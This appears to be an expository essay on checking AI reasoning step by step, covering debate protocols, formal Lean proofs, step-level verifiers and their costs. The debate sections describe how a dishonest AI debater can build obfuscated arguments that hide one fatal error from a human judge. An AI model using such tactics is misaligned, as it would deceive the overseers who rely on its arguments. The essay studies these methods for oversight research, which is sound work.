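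The committee could do this with the two imaginary hospitals that differ only in how many patients have kidney disease. If the model consistently answers "yes" for one and "no" for the other, kidney disease must have affected its answers, and a translation that never mentions kidneys has missed something. If the model answers "yes" for both, the test is less informative, because the model may still have evaluated kidney disease and ruled it out as a factor.

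## Whether sound steps add up to a sound conclusion

An overseer may find every step of an argument clear, with nothing hidden in it, and still have little reason to believe the conclusion. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that 100 steps are all right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If errors are independent, 1,000 steps that are each 99.9% likely to be correct have about a 37% chance of all being correct, roughly the same as 100 steps at 99%. To be 99% sure of the whole argument, the overseer needs to be about 99.99% sure of each step if there are 100 steps, and 99.999% sure if there are 1,000. Dividing an argument into ten times as many steps therefore helps only if it cuts the error rate of each step by more than a factor of ten.

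### When multiplying is too gloomy or too hopeful

The multiplication is often too pessimistic because it counts every error as fatal. The hospital can get the changeover cost in step 9 badly wrong and still make the right recommendation. People also catch errors. If a second check finds nine out of ten mistakes in a 100-step argument, the chance that none remain rises from 37% to about 90%.

The estimate that a 100-step argument will be entirely right about 37% of the time is too hopeful if the 99% figure for each step depends on checks that share a weakness. If two checkers' mistakes are linked as the two pharmacists' were, both miss a problem 5.5% of the time instead of 1%, and the argument will be entirely right only about 0.3% of the time. Voting on each step does not solve this, because doctors who learned the same mistake will vote for it together.

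The relation between errors in different steps matters even more. Here are three arguments of 100 steps:

| How the errors are related | Chance that a given step is right | Chance that the argument is right |
|---|---|---|
| All the steps depend on one doubtful assumption | 99% | 99% |
| Errors are independent | 99% | 37% |
| Exactly one step is wrong, and nobody knows which | 99% | 0% |

An overseer who measures the reliability of single steps gets 99% in all three cases and cannot tell them apart.

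### Obfuscated arguments

A dishonest debater can produce the last of these cases deliberately. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. An argument contains a fatal error, and both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the error is. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, which is also what a dishonest critic would say about a sound argument.

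Their simplest example, slightly adapted here, is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two large primes. The honest debater runs a fast test which proves that the number has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater says that it has none. If the number has factors, one must be smaller than its square root, so the dishonest debater picks some number X below the square root and makes two claims: there is no factor below X, and there is none between X and the square root. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but would have to factor the number to say which. If the dishonest debater keeps halving the ranges, after ten rounds she has 1,024 claims and only one is false. Even a judge who could somehow check 20 of them at random would have only a 2% chance of finding it.

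Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to defeat debate, since a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for factors. They worried more about what happened when people debated physics problems about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but failed at least one easy physics question, so the problems were hard for them. The team found several other dishonest tactics and countered them. For instance, when debaters exploited vague wording, a new rule let the opponent question a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the vague statement. But the team found no rule that stopped obfuscation. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied.

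Honest arguments looked fairly similar. Two of them already had about 30 claims each with less than half of the tree written out, and on the claim the debaters disagreed about most, one put the probability at roughly 100% and the other at 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident about one claim to side with the honest debater, which the team thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

The evidence consists of worked examples, with no measure of how often judges were fooled. The team also had not systematically asked other experts to look for the errors, so some may have been easier to find than they seemed. But a dishonest debater only needs to confuse the judge, and an expert who senses that an argument is suspicious may be unable to explain why. Someone who has solved hundreds of physics problems can have good reason to distrust an argument because "this way of setting up the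 problem feels messy", but hearing that gives a judge without the same experience little reason to reject it.

### Why smaller steps do not remove the problem

Barnes and Christiano also gave a recipe in formal logic. Write P ⇒ Q for "if P, then Q", which is false only when P is true and Q is false. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks some claim A that has a 50% chance of being true. She then asserts both A and A ⇒ F, which together imply F. Exactly one of them is false. She defends each with two more claims, using B and C, which also have a 50% chance of being true:

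| What is actually the case | The only false claim of the four |
|---|---|
| A is false and B is true | B ⇒ A |
| A is false and B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| A is true and C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| A is true and C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

Each of the four claims has a 75% chance of being true. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, each with a 99.9% chance of being true, and exactly one is still false. Dividing the argument further has made each step look more reliable without improving the argument. An overseer who stops dividing when a step is at least 99.9% likely to be right would accept this argument. A p × c budget for the whole tree would reject it if someone added up all 1,024 risks, but it would also reject an honest argument with the same figures.

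Amplification has a similar weakness. A tree of questions may include some that the model cannot answer, and there is not always a way to tell such a tree from a good one without expanding both completely.

One remedy is to make each debater write out the whole argument in steps the judge can follow, so that the opponent can quote any step that lacks support. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the full argument can be far too long to write even when the AI's own reasoning is short. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, judges can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which are roughly those with a written proof short enough for a fast checker to verify. This is much less than debate's inventors had hoped for. Their theory covered PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory however long it runs, but it assumed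 debaters with unlimited computing power. To be trusted, an argument has to be small enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion holds despite a few flaws.

### Prover-estimator debate

The second of those options is the basis of a newer kind of debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, has to defend an answer. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find her mistake and only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. They proceed as follows:

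1. Alice answers the root question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice divides the question into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They divide that subclaim in the same way, and continue until they reach a claim that a human can judge.

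At each level, Alice gains points if Bob's next set of estimates contradicts his previous one in the direction she named, and loses points if the contradiction is in the other direction. At the bottom level, the human's judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

Suppose the hospital's records show that drug B reacts badly with exactly one of 256 other drugs that its patients take, but not with which one. Alice claims that all 256 are safe and divides them into four groups of 64. In the older kind of debate, Bob would have to name the group with the dangerous drug. Now he can answer that each group has a 75% chance of being safe and that there is no chance that all four are. To keep the sums short, let a pharmacist check whichever group Alice picks. If Alice says that 75% is too low, she gains 0.25 points when the group is safe and loses 0.75 when it is not. As she doesn't know where the dangerous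 drug is either, her average gain is

0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0

Her obfuscation earns her nothing, and Bob needed only to be honest about his uncertainty.

The weak point is an honest Alice whose argument is just as fragile. Bob can give slightly low probabilities to many true subclaims, and if the argument needs all of them, he makes the conclusion look false while being only a little wrong about each part. The protocol therefore requires honest arguments to be stable. Let ε be the largest chance that any one subclaim has the wrong answer. A division is ρ-stable if, however the errors are related,

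chance that the combined answer is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

The paper illustrates this with drug research. If two-thirds of the studies support the conclusion that a drug works, a quarter of those have to be wrong before the majority disappears, which makes ρ equal to 4. With a 1% chance of error in each study, the majority is wrong at most 4% of the time, even if the errors are linked in the worst possible way. A chain of 200 steps that all have to be right has ρ = 200, and a 1% chance of error in each step could make it wrong every time.

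Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in this game, if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her division is stable, telling the truth guarantees her a minimum average score, no matter how much computing power Bob has. They also prove that if she gives wrong answers, Bob has a strategy that lowers her average score in proportion, even when neither of them can locate the flaw. Together these results imply that if training reaches the right kind of equilibrium, Alice answers nearly every question correctly.

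The result depends on conditions that may be hard to meet. The proof shows that Bob has a good strategy by describing a procedure that would produce it, but nobody can run that procedure because it needs the correct answers. Training would have to find the strategy another way. The computation Bob needs also includes a factor of 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims in one division. That factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to divide each question into only a few parts. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so a judge can still side with the wrong debater on a particular one.

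The protocol's biggest limitation is that it rejects true arguments if they are unstable, because it cannot distinguish them from obfuscated ones. This failure is safe, but Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to separate honest long arguments from dishonest ones, and the protocol does not provide one. It helps where many independent pieces of evidence support an answer. How often that happens in practice is an open question, and the paper contains no experiments.

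Stability also does not help when the human judging at the bottom of the tree is wrong. The hospital's tree has only ten steps, so its ρ is at most ten. But if the judge shares the confident doctor's belief that heart drugs work the same way at any age, Alice can steer the debate to step 3 and win points from Bob even though he is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such systematic human errors as an unsolved problem.

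The paper's own main theorem was wrong in an earlier version, because that version defined stability using the chance of each subclaim given the others instead of the chance of each by itself. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected version of July 2026 lists them as authors.

### Errors that appear after the step that caused them

An overseer can look for an error in the wrong place even when no one is being dishonest. Suppose a model reads that a patient has swollen ankles and is short of breath, and concludes that her heart is failing, when the cause is her kidneys. It predicts that a scan will show a weak heart, but the scan shows a healthy one. An overseer who compares each line with the lines before it will accept the diagnosis as plausible and object only when the scan comes in. But the mistake was in the diagnosis, and the prediction followed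 correctly from it.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, prove that checking each step only against earlier steps cannot always find the earliest point where a problem could be detected. Their method also checks whether each step is a good basis for the next one. When a step passes the first check but fails the second, the method divides that part of the reasoning more finely and checks again. It then lists up to five suspect steps, has a model rewrite each one, and checks whether the inconsistency disappears.

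They compared this with a forward-only method, using the same four language models for both on the first two sets of problems and one model on the last:

| Test | Forward checking only | Also checking the next step |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics: first error found | 68–80% | 68–81% |
| Medical reasoning: first error found | 12–34% | 27–42% |
| Medical reasoning: sound reasoning accepted | 59–88% | 49–87% |
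| Adding up a triangle of numbers, shallowest version | 99% | 98% |
| The same, deepest version | 47% | 57% |

The gain is small in school mathematics and larger in medicine, where a wrong diagnosis can lead to many sensible-looking lines. The researchers inserted the medical errors, though, so natural ones may behave differently. The method also rejects sound reasoning more often. Finer division did help here, because the method used it only where the two checks disagreed. When the team removed that stage, one model's success at finding errors in school mathematics fell from 68% to 51%.

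This complicates schemes in which overseers mark steps in order. Lightman and colleagues' labellers stopped at the first mistake they saw. If that was only the first visible consequence of an earlier mistake, the marks would train a model to treat the earlier faulty line as correct. Factored oversight can make this worse, because an overseer with a self-contained task never sees how later steps use her answer. Showing her the next step would help, but it would make her task less independent.

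### Formal proof and the Riemann hypothesis

Every step in a formal proof follows a fixed rule of logic that cannot lead from true statements to a false one, so if the starting points are true, the conclusion is true no matter how many steps the proof has. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers generally do the checking because there are so many steps.

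Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks them. Lean's creator, de Moura (2025), points out that nobody has to trust the kernel, since anyone can export a proof and check it with a different program.

The largest test so far came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean and came with no readable paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that this was because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A day later, the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).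 On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, also written with Claude, that proves exactly the same statements.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes checks of both the long and short versions of the proof. Lean's kernel and a second, independently written one accepted the long version, and six kernels accepted the short one. If people had read the proofs instead and overlooked an error in one line out of every ten million, the chance of a flawless proof would have been about 18% for the long version and 99% for the short one. With formal checking, the long version was no less certain than the short one, so mathematicians did not need to wait for the short one before accepting the result.

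On the same day, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft of an ordinary proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, which claimed to prove a more general form of the hypothesis. One expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people using AI models had reported problems.

The checking program can itself be wrong, and different checkers can share an error. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a false proof that the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers, is untrue. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that an outdated copy of an independent checker also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug. A third checker had the same bug as the official kernel because its programmer had copied the relevant part, so agreement between those two would not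 have been evidence that the proof was correct. Lean's developers fixed the bug within days. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes a new kernel that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, and a translation of that kernel into another programming language to guard against bugs in Lean's compiler. The new kernel and its translation both accepted the Riemann proof.

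### What people still have to judge

A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. There was little doubt that the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis did. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported on it long before anyone had a proof, and experts in number theory had examined it. After Alpöge released his proof, two separate programs confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. People had to judge a short definition, however long the proof was.

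Other formal proofs have had less scrutiny. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends four checks before anyone trusts Lean code written by AI, starting with whether the formal statement matches the informal one. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of papers on open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) reports complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results. Four days after the release, they noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The website Left to Solve has since invited people to use AI agents on tens of thousands of open problems. Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026) reports that many of the proofs the site's software accepted addressed the wrong questions.

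A valid formal proof also does not show that the written argument it supposedly translates is sound. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The faulty proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. When asked to translate this argument into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. The theorem is true and the Lean proof establishes it, but the written proof is still wrong. An overseer who wants to know whether a model's reasoning is sound must therefore also check that the formal proof follows the written steps.

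DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object to the whole approach. They argue that a theorem becomes credible when people read it, criticise it and absorb it into their work, and that machines cannot replace this process. This is hard to reconcile with the Riemann proof, which mathematicians accepted as true before anyone understood it. The argument better describes how people come to understand a proof. Two days after the Riemann proof's release, Rubinstein's draft explanation already ran to 265 pages and still depended on thirteen statements it did not prove.

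### Why most questions lack such rules

Few of the hospital's questions have rules that preserve truth. Step 3, for example, can be split into one-year steps: patients aged 61 are similar enough to patients aged 62 for the trial's result to carry over, patients aged 62 are similar enough to patients aged 63, and so on. Every competent doctor would accept each of the 13 steps from 61 to 74, and by the same reasoning would have to accept that the result applies to patients aged 100. No single step is clearly wrong, but "similar enough" does not hold across a chain of steps the way "equal to" does. Smaller steps make this problem worse, because a doctor would be more likely to object to a single step from 61 to 74.

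Rules about evidence also have exceptions. A drug that prevents deaths in a good trial will usually prevent them elsewhere, which is a sound reason to expect drug B to work at the hospital. Learning that a quarter of the hospital's patients have kidney disease weakens that conclusion without showing that any earlier step was false. This cannot happen in a formal proof, because a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when another premise is added.

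With the 15-year rule, a kernel could check the answer to step 3, but not the choice of limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters supply Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. In the hospital's tree, a Lean proof would settle the multiplication in step 8, while step 3 would go to debate. The answer to step 3 would then depend on how many independent pieces of evidence the two sides could find about older patients with weak kidneys.

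## What finer checking costs and what it buys

A computer can check millions of lines of formal proof with very little computation per line, so mathematicians have no reason to check fewer. When people or language models do the checking, each check takes time, money or computation (its verification cost), and part of that is the same no matter how short the step is. A pharmacist who checks one subtraction in the hospital's tree still has to open the file and find out what the two numbers mean. Total verification cost therefore rises as steps get smaller and more numerous. Whether the extra checking is worthwhile depends on how many more errors the smaller steps expose.

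### A simple cost model

Suppose each check has a fixed cost F, plus a cost i for every elementary operation in the step. Checking a step of m operations then costs F + i × m, or

F/m + i

per operation. Longer steps spread the fixed cost over more operations, but a checker who takes in more at once will usually overlook more.

Take a piece of reasoning with 1,000 operations and ten errors, and let F = 5 and i = 1. All the numbers here are illustrative, including the shares of errors missed:

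| Operations per step | Cost of checking | Errors missed | Total if a missed error costs 1,000 | Total if a missed error costs 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 2% | 6,200 | 26,000 |
| 10 | 1,500 | 5% | 2,000 | 51,500 |
| 50 | 1,100 | 30% | 4,100 | 301,100 |

Of these three step sizes, 50 operations is best when a missed error costs less than 160, ten is best between 160 and 15,000, and one is best above 15,000. The same reasoning can therefore call for different step sizes depending on the cost of a missed error, much as the p × c criterion implies.

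These results depend heavily on the miss rates. If checkers missed 5% of errors in single operations instead of 2%, steps of ten operations would be better whatever the stakes. This could easily happen if an operation can be understood only alongside the operations around it.

Steps of unequal size can lower the totals further. Suppose a checker suspects that all ten errors lie in one stretch of 100 operations, examines that stretch one operation at a time, and checks the rest in steps of 50. If the checker is right, the totals fall to 1,790 and 21,590, lower than in any row of the table. But if one of the ten errors lies outside the stretch, the totals rise to 2,070 and 49,590, and the best uniform step size gives a lower total in both cases.

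The model also leaves out false alarms. If checkers wrongly object to 1% of sound steps and settling each objection costs 100, false alarms add about 1,000 to the total cost with single-operation steps and less than 100 with ten-operation steps.

If one unit is a minute of someone's time, checking the 1,000 operations takes 100 hours one at a time and 25 hours in steps of ten. Measured values of F and i for human checkers would be more useful, but the experiments described below measure tokens, computation or dollars rather than people's time. In Ought's relay, reading earlier notes could take up a player's whole turn, but checking a finished step may require less reading than continuing someone else's work.

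### A million steps, one call each

The strongest case for minimal steps is the Towers of Hanoi experiment by Meyerson and colleagues, which asked for one move per call and put each move to a vote. They first tested several models on a random sample of moves to estimate each one's error rate, then used the estimates to work out which model would be cheapest and how many votes ahead an answer had to be to win. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does no lengthy reasoning, and a lead of three votes. Their choice saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered, but the experiment still took more than three million calls.

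Before counting votes, the system also discarded any answer that was over 750 tokens or in the wrong format. It used a length limit because answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. Discarding an answer wastes little computation because each answer contains only one move.

Their formulas give the cost of larger steps. Let s be the number of moves, p the chance that the model gets a move right, k the lead needed, c the cost of one move's worth of output, and m the number of moves per call. The whole puzzle then costs approximately

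c × s × k / (pᵐ⁻¹ × (2p − 1))

The lead k grows only with the logarithm of the puzzle's length s, so a much longer puzzle needs just a few more votes per move. But the computation needed rises exponentially with m, the number of moves per step, because votes count together only if they match on every move in the step, and long sequences rarely match.

The formula assumes that a call making ten moves costs ten times as much as a call making one, which leaves out any fixed cost. In practice, every call has to read the rules, the strategy and the position of the disks. The table below shows the cost per move for p = 0.99 and a 95% chance of finishing, first with c = 1 and no fixed cost, and then with the F = 5 and i = 1 of the simple model:

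| Moves per call | Lead needed | Cost per move, no fixed cost | Cost per move, with fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.1 | 24.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 3 | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| 1,000 | 3 | about 70,000 | about 70,000 |

Very long steps are unworkable with or without a fixed cost per call. When there is a fixed cost, however, making ten moves per call is much cheaper than making one. This calculation somewhat understates the cost of long calls, because it assumes that p stays at 0.99 as the model writes more, and models tend to make more mistakes as a text grows. So the formulas give good reason to avoid long steps, but weaker reason to make steps as short as possible.

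### How much depends on knowing the procedure

Each call in the Hanoi experiment received a rule that determines the next move: if the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that does not involve it. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish having an insight from carrying it out, and they tested only the second. They acknowledge that a program could solve the puzzle too, but they wanted to find out whether language models can follow instructions a million times without an error.

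Because the procedure was known, the team also knew the right answer to every move, so it could measure p cheaply and choose the lead before paying for the full run. For step 3, the hospital's committee has no rule to follow and no correct answers for measuring how often its doctors are wrong.

In a preliminary test, the system had to work out for itself how to split multiplication problems. Some calls proposed ways to split a problem into two smaller ones, and others voted on the proposals and on the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Finding the splits takes more than following a given rule, but schools teach long multiplication and the model's training data surely covered it, so the test provides little evidence about questions that nobody knows how to split.

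A model may fail even when it is given a known procedure. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) used a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, in which red and blue pieces on a single row have to swap sides by sliding and jumping. With 13 pieces of each colour, it takes 195 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini received the full strategy, made one move per call and voted with a lead of three, much as in the Hanoi experiment. It never finished the puzzle in 50 attempts.

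Most of the moves were easy for the model, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time and usually in the same way, so more votes only confirmed the mistake. It typically chose the right move and then dropped a piece while copying a long row of identical ones. The next call received only the faulty row, so nothing in the process could correct the error.

Pushkin and Abbé's remedy makes the step larger when the model's answers disagree. The system requests a single move several times and accepts the answer if all the calls agree. Otherwise, the model generates eight moves in a row, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and the system chooses the disputed move by vote. With this method, o4-mini finished 76% of the time, using about 7.0 million tokens per attempt, compared with 1.5 million for voting on single moves.

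Here the model needed to be given more of the problem at once, although the usual advice is to divide a step when judges disagree about it. The method also relies on disagreement between votes to reveal errors, but with 17 pieces of each colour, votes from the newer GPT-5.2 agreed on a wrong answer so often that the team raised the number of votes per move to 70. An attempt then used about 44 million tokens.

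Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, derive a best step size from two opposing effects. An agent makes more mistakes as it carries more text, while passing the work to a new agent loses information. Let h be the extra chance of failure from one handoff, and let a be the amount by which each step already done raises the chance of failing the next. When both are small and the task is long, the best number of steps per agent is about

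√(2h / a)

In one example, an agent reconciles a ledger one transaction at a time. If each handoff adds a 2% chance of failure, and each transaction an agent handles raises its chance of failing on the next by 0.2 percentage points, the best number of transactions between handoffs is √20, or about 4.5. If handoffs were four times as likely to cause failure, that number would only double.

They then measured both effects for one model on ledger problems and used the results to predict that a chain of agents with five transactions each would beat a single agent on ledgers of more than about ten transactions. The chain did so at all three lengths they tested, which were 20, 50 and 100 transactions. These agents were doing the work and not checking it, but an overseer who receives one step without its background loses information in much the same way.

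### Checking sums and checking prose

*Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides finished solutions rather than the work of producing them. In its formal task, a program starts with a row of numbers and adds each neighbouring pair to make a shorter row, repeating this until one number is left. Half the time, the program changes a digit in one of the sums. A language model then looks for a mistake, either by reading the whole calculation or by checking each addition in a separate call.

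The score combines the share of sound calculations that the model accepts with the share of faulty ones in which it finds the first error, and 100 is perfect. For the largest of the four Qwen models they tested, the scores were:

| Additions in the calculation | One check of everything | One check per addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6 | 98.7 |
| 6 | 93.3 | 97.9 |
| 15 | 46.3 | 98.1 |
| 28 | 49.5 | 98.1 |

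The model's score fell only a few points when it read six additions together, but roughly halved when it read 15 together. Reading about six at a time might therefore work almost as well as reading one at a time and take a sixth of the calls, though Fang and colleagues did not test this.

For mathematical solutions written in prose, the model checked one paragraph at a time, with all the earlier paragraphs it had accepted in view. One problem asks for the cost of snowshoes for six dogs at $12 a pair. The solution counts 24 legs and calculates the price of 24 pairs, although a pair covers two legs. The model accepted this when it read the whole solution at once but caught the error when it checked the third paragraph separately. Checking by paragraph raised the largest Qwen model's score from 75.6 to 80.3 on school problems and from 48.9 to 62.2 on olympiad problems.

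They recommend atomic steps for formal work and larger blocks for prose, since prose is hard to cut into single claims without losing what each claim depends on. That is plausible, but they never tried both sizes on the same task. They compared their method with one that gives the checker only the premises it judges necessary for each step. A mid-sized Qwen model scored 78.1 on school problems with all the earlier paragraphs and 70.0 with selected premises. This suggests that checkers need context, but it does not show how large a step should be.

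Finer checking was several times more expensive. For the same mid-sized model, checking every addition separately cost $1.33 for 500 calculations, compared with $0.14 for single-pass checks. Checking solutions to 400 school problems paragraph by paragraph cost $0.36 instead of $0.10. For a language model checking school mathematics, the extra 26 cents is good value. If half of the 400 solutions contained an error, paragraph checks would have located about 47 more errors and rejected about seven more sound solutions.

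The fixed overhead of each check grows with the length of the text when the check includes everything before it. A checker who goes through ten equal paragraphs this way reads 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 paragraphs. Showing only the relevant earlier paragraphs would save most of that reading, but someone would have to decide which ones are relevant.

More checks also create more chances to reject correct work. On the olympiad problems, Meta's Llama 3.3 found the first error in 57% of faulty solutions when it checked by paragraph, up from 31%, but it accepted only 65% of the sound solutions, down from 90%. A false-alarm rate of 4% per paragraph would have about this effect, since a sound solution of ten paragraphs would then pass only 66% of the time. Larger units can cause false alarms too. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) found that when language models reviewed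 an agent's planned actions, longer review units increased both catches and false alarms. The models discriminated best between good and bad actions when they reviewed one or two at a time.

### How often to check while a model works

Checks can also steer a model while it is still solving a problem. The model writes several partial solutions, a second model scores them, and the system continues only the best. In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) varied how often they scored the partial solutions, from after every step to after every fourth. A step was a block of text ending in a blank line. They suspected that the usual scoring after every step was wasteful, because over half the time the score changed by less than 1% of its range across two steps.

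Suppose the system keeps 16 partial solutions, tries four continuations of each, and needs 12 steps to finish. If it scores every step, it makes 768 checks and the model writes 768 steps. If it scores only every third step, it makes 256 checks and the model writes 384 steps, because the model writes alternatives only for the steps that will be scored. Most of the computation saved in the experiments came from writing fewer steps, so the saving doesn't measure how much computation the checks themselves take.

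The best interval between checks depended on the model. On 500 competition problems, a strong mathematics model reached about 88% accuracy with a check every third step, and needed four times as much computation to nearly match that with a check at every step. A weaker general-purpose model did best with a check at every step. When Chen and colleagues used separate practice problems to choose the interval for each level of difficulty, the strong model solved 90.1% of the problems. It solved 87.0% with a check at every step and 87.6% when the system scored only finished solutions, and both of those methods used about twice as much computation.

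Difficulty had a less consistent effect. Within the set of 500, harder problems needed more frequent checks, but on AIME, a harder competition, less frequent checks tended to do better once the system had a medium or large budget. Chen and colleagues suggest that hard problems may benefit more from trying many approaches, or that the scoring model may be less reliable on them.

Chen and colleagues found that a larger compute budget generally makes sparse checking more attractive. Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026), in *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (GRACE), instead derive a threshold above which a larger budget favours fine checking. Their derivation leaves the extra compute as the only reason not to use finer checks, because it assumes that they are more accurate. An overseer still needs to find out whether that assumption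 is true.

Their own results fit the theory only in part:

| Problems and budget | Whole solutions scored | Every step scored |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, 4 attempts | 88.3% | 85.7% |
| Hard, 4 attempts | 41.2% | 43.8% |
| Easy, 32 attempts | 89.7% | 87.4% |
| Hard, 32 attempts | 55.4% | 63.1% |

Step-level scoring was still behind on easy problems when the budget was high, despite the paper's claim that it wins at every difficulty with such a budget. The two methods also used different scoring models, so step size may not explain the gaps between them. The theory's threshold is hard to interpret because it measures difficulty by the chance that a random solution is correct, which is higher for easy problems. The finding that step-level scoring helps more on hard problems is believable, but the formula is not a reliable way to choose a step size.

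Both teams counted correct final answers, so a mistake meant one wrong answer on a test, whereas an overseer may be guarding against a mistake that would kill people. In the simple cost model, higher stakes favour smaller steps, so the overseer should probably check more often than these experiments suggest, provided the smaller steps do expose more errors.

### Step-level supervision since 2022

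Researchers first used step-level checks mainly to train models. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on final answers with feedback on each step for school mathematics problems. Both produced similar numbers of correct answers, and feedback on answers needed less labelling. But avoiding right answers reached by faulty reasoning required step-level feedback or a scoring model that imitated it. A year later, Lightman and colleagues found that step-level feedback also helped to pick out more correct answers on harder problems.

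The trained scoring models that followed were not always reliable. Fang and colleagues list published results for four of them, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on the problems they used for checking by paragraph. On the olympiad set, the four accepted only 8% to 18% of the sound solutions. An ordinary Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, not trained as a checker, accepted 75% when it went paragraph by paragraph. It located the first error in only 30% of the faulty solutions, compared with 32% to 71% for the trained models. However, a checker that rejects nearly everything will find many errors, and an overseer would soon start to ignore its results.

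The small model trained without human marks now does better, averaging 85.2 on ProcessBench. Fang and colleagues' best scores on the same test were 80.3 on school problems and 65.2 on olympiad problems.

Newer systems also combine checks of different sizes. *QED* (2026) describes a program that tries to prove open mathematical problems. For hard problems, it first writes a plan whose steps are precise mathematical statements. It labels each step with its difficulty, the steps it depends on, and whether it is a "key step", meaning the most novel and difficult part. One checker then examines the structure of the proof, including whether it follows the plan, and another examines the details. If the proof contains errors, the program writes a new one from the same plan, or starts again with a new plan if the approach is flawed. An overseer could use the step labels to decide where to look more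 closely, although a model that misjudges a step may also label it as easy.

All these methods judge what a model has written, which may differ from how it reached its answer.

### What a check rests on

How finely someone divides the reasoning is a separate matter from what each verdict is based on. The hospital's committee could check the whole recommendation or a single step, and in either case it could rely on a model's opinion, a calculation or a test:

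| | A model's opinion | A calculation | A test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole recommendation | "The case for drug B looks sound" | Recompute every figure in the file | Give drug B to some of the hospital's patients and compare results |
| One step | "The patients are similar enough" | 600 × €50 = €30,000 | Measure drug B in the blood of patients with weak kidneys |

Moving from the top row to the bottom makes the checks finer, but they still rest on opinion, however many steps they cover. If those opinions all come from one model, they may share its mistakes.

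Yin (2026) makes this distinction in *Grading the Graders*, a review of 17 papers on checking language models, and ranks checks by where their standard comes from. From lowest to highest, the standards are a model's own claim that it is right, fixed rules taken from the problem, independent facts such as a measurement or the result of running a program, and formal proof. Yin also puts a second language model's opinion in the lowest rank, even though it comes from outside the first model, because the two models may make errors for the same reasons. Yin assessed 11 of the papers from their abstracts only, so the review is a rough guide to the field, but the distinction does not depend on how well it covers those papers.

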